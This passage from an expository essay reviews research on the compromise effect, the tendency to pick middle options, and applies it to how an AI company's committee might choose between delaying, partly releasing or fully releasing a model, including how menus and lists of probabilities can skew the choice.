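| Half release | −50 | – | −50 | −100 |
| Full release | −100 | −50 | – | −150 |

Any two of the options tie when only those two are offered. When all three are offered, the half release has the highest total, although it is worth no more than the others. It would still have the highest total if extra harm made it worth almost 10 less than full release or delay.

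Another explanation is that a middle option is easier to defend. Simonson expected the effect to be stronger among people who thought they would have to justify their choices to others. It was stronger in a pilot study with 147 students. In the larger experiment the difference was not significant, but students at two of the three universities were less convinced that anyone would question them.

Simonson also asked 100 other students to predict how a class would judge each choice. They expected a middle choice to attract less criticism, but they didn't think it would be easier to justify. When Simonson asked which kind of person they would be more likely to criticise, 65 said someone who tends not to choose middle options, and 35 said someone who does. They described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" and willing to settle for mediocrity.

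These results suggest that people choose the middle option more to avoid blame than because they have a good argument for it. An executive who delays a model may be blamed for lost sales, and one who releases it may be blamed for any harm. A limited release offers some defence against both. Simonson points out that when people don't know what their critics prefer, the middle option has the smallest maximum error. Choosing it for this reason is similar to minimax regret, but it limits disagreement with the critics instead of the harm from a wrong decision.

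The two explanations can both be true. *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) uses one model for both a single person's compromises and bargaining between two people. In this model, a person torn between two considerations in effect negotiates with themselves.

### How robust the effect is

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect in experiments. Herne (1999) found that it persisted when people chose among gambles for real money. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies and found that adding an option at one end raised the middle option's share on average. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), covering 142 observations, also found that people chose middle options significantly more often. But the effect's size varied greatly with the experiment's design, and different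 ways of measuring it sometimes led to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens it.

It is less clear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. According to Neumann and colleagues, Simonson himself argued in 2008 that researchers may have overstated the importance of such findings because some are so easy to demonstrate.

Age may affect how often people choose the middle option. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes an unpublished study of nearly 200 people in which young adults chose the middle of three options 41% of the time and older people almost 61%. But Neumann and colleagues found no significant difference between undergraduates and other groups.

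### Choosing in pairs

Most of this research is about people choosing alone, but several people usually have a say in a release decision. Boldt and Arora (2017), in *Dyadic Compromise Effect*, studied joint choices by students and then by married couples choosing retirement investments. They found strong evidence of the compromise effect in both groups. If the person with more at stake tended to choose the middle option when alone, the pair was likely to choose it too. The effect weakened when people prone to it were taught about it.

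Nikolova and Lamberton (2016), in *Men and the Middle*, found that pairs of women and mixed pairs favoured the middle option about as much as individuals did, but pairs of men favoured it less. They argue this is because men choosing together feel pressure to appear masculine and associate moderation with femininity. When the men had a chance to signal their masculinity beforehand, they chose the middle option as often as pairs of women did.

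The research included four experiments with 1,204 students and a fifth with 673 people online. In an experiment on choosing a grill, about 40% of male pairs compromised, compared with roughly 70% of the other pairs, according to The Washington Post's *Men can’t compromise without women around, study says*. Boston College's press release, *Compromise nearly guaranteed when a woman is involved in decision-making pairs* (2016), therefore seems to exaggerate when it claims that pairs of men hardly ever compromised.

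None of these studies tests a decision about deploying AI, and how people choose a grill is only indirect evidence of how a company chooses a release plan. *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) is somewhat closer because it studies the compromise effect in policy choices. A release committee has more members than a couple, more expertise, more time and much more at stake.

Simonson and Tversky expect the effect to be weaker when people have well-established preferences. Advisers A and B, who have firm estimates of 2% and 20%, may therefore be fairly resistant to it. A chief executive who must decide between them without a settled view is more like the students choosing calculators.

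### Lists of numbers

The layout of a list can also distort the estimates a committee relies on. Economists often measure people's attitudes to risk by asking them to choose between a gamble and each sure amount on a list, then seeing where they switch. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) tested this method with 550 participants in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*. One gamble offered a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, so it was worth $55 on average. The list had seven sure amounts, from $57 down to $53.60.

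Each list came in five versions, with the same amounts at the top and bottom but different ones in between. Participants tended to switch near the middle rows, whichever amounts those rows contained. Beauchamp and colleagues estimate that the extra appeal of the middle rows was equivalent to 17–23% of the gambles' monetary value. In one version, the effect made participants appear to have almost no loss aversion. The software filled in some answers automatically, which may have exaggerated the effect. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but the results were similar for the real-money choices alone.

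A company could make the same mistake when it asks advisers for probabilities. Suppose an unsure adviser picks the middle figure from a list. If the list is 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the estimate is 5%, which makes full release worth +50. If the list is 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, the estimate is 20%, which makes full release worth −100. The company can avoid this by asking for a number without offering a list.

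### How the menu can favour a plan

Whoever writes the list of options can make almost any plan look moderate by choosing what goes on either side of it:

| Options on the list | Middle option |
|---|---|
| Delay; 1,000 vetted users; half of all users | 1,000 vetted users |
| Delay; half of all users; full hosted release | Half of all users |
| Half of all users; full hosted release; published weights | Full hosted release |

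Depending on which plans are listed, the middle option can be as small as a release to 1,000 users or as large as a release to everyone, although each plan's benefits and risks stay the same. The person writing the list may not intend to mislead anyone. Simonson and Tversky describe Williams-Sonoma, a retailer that sold a bread maker for $275 and later added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the new model, but sales of the old one almost doubled, apparently to the company's surprise. This is an anecdote, and Simonson and Tversky attribute the increase to the old model looking like a bargain rather than to its position in the middle.

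An option can affect what people choose even when it is unavailable. Simonson and Tversky report that 43% of people chose a 14-hour calculator battery over a 12-hour one that was less likely to corrode. The share rose to 60% when the list also included an unavailable 16-hour battery. A proposal to publish the model's weights could therefore make a full hosted release look moderate, even after the company has ruled out publishing them.

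Scores can have a similar effect. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, found that people treat an option with equal scores on two qualities as the compromise, even if it is at one end of the list. In an experiment with 360 students, 57–60% chose such an option from the end of a three-item list, and about 21% chose the middle option. A release plan that scores 60 out of 100 for both benefit and safety may therefore look balanced. Changing the safety scale so that the same plan scored 80 would make it look less balanced without making it safer.

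Offering a longer list of options may not solve the problem. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 people, in which longer lists led people to choose more extreme options. A longer list often has several options near each end, so each one seems less extreme. For example, releasing a model to 90% of users may look cautious on a list that also includes 95%, 98% and 100%.

### Two checks

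A decision-maker who favours the middle option can remove one extreme from the list and see whether the choice changes, then put it back and remove the other. If they aim to maximise expected value, removing an option they would not have chosen should make no difference. For example, with convex harm and a probability of 11%, the best partial release has a higher expected value than either delay or full release, so it remains the best choice whichever of the two is removed.

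This works best with people who haven't seen the longer list, because an option can influence a choice even after it becomes unavailable. The company should also ask advisers individually instead of repeating a vote, because a voting cycle could also change the result. A changed choice is a reason to recheck the figures, but it doesn't show the new choice is better.

The other check is to argue for the middle option against each extreme separately, with figures for each comparison. Suppose harm is proportional to exposure, the probability of harm is 11%, and someone proposes serving half the users. Compared with full release, this gives up 50 units of benefit and avoids 55 of expected harm, a net gain of 5. Compared with delay, it adds 50 units of benefit and 55 of expected harm, a net loss of 5. Being safer than full release is therefore no reason to prefer the plan to delay. If harm levels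 off as exposure grows, the half release can be worse than both extremes.

Simonson and Tversky suggest that context should matter less when people judge each option separately, which gives this check some support. More discussion alone may not help. When Simonson asked 21 graduate students to think aloud while choosing, those who picked the middle option usually talked for longer and were more likely to say the decision was difficult.

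### When the menu carries information

Choosing the middle can also be reasonable. *Extending Compromise Models* describes an argument by Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer that people may know how their needs compare with other people's without knowing which product would meet them. Someone buying a rucksack may not know how many litres it should hold, but may know that they pack about as much as most people. If the shop stocks sizes that suit its customers, the middle one is a sensible guess.

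Inferences about the market can't explain every result. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras, so participants could learn nothing new about the market from the shorter list, but the effect remained. Herne's participants also favoured the middle option when choosing among gambles for money.

If experienced security staff list only the release plans they consider workable, a chief executive without reliable estimates might learn from the range how much exposure is sensible for a typical model. The middle option would be a poor guide if the new model were unusually dangerous, or if the person who wrote the list wanted a particular plan chosen. The chief executive could ask why each plan is on the list and which ones the staff left out.
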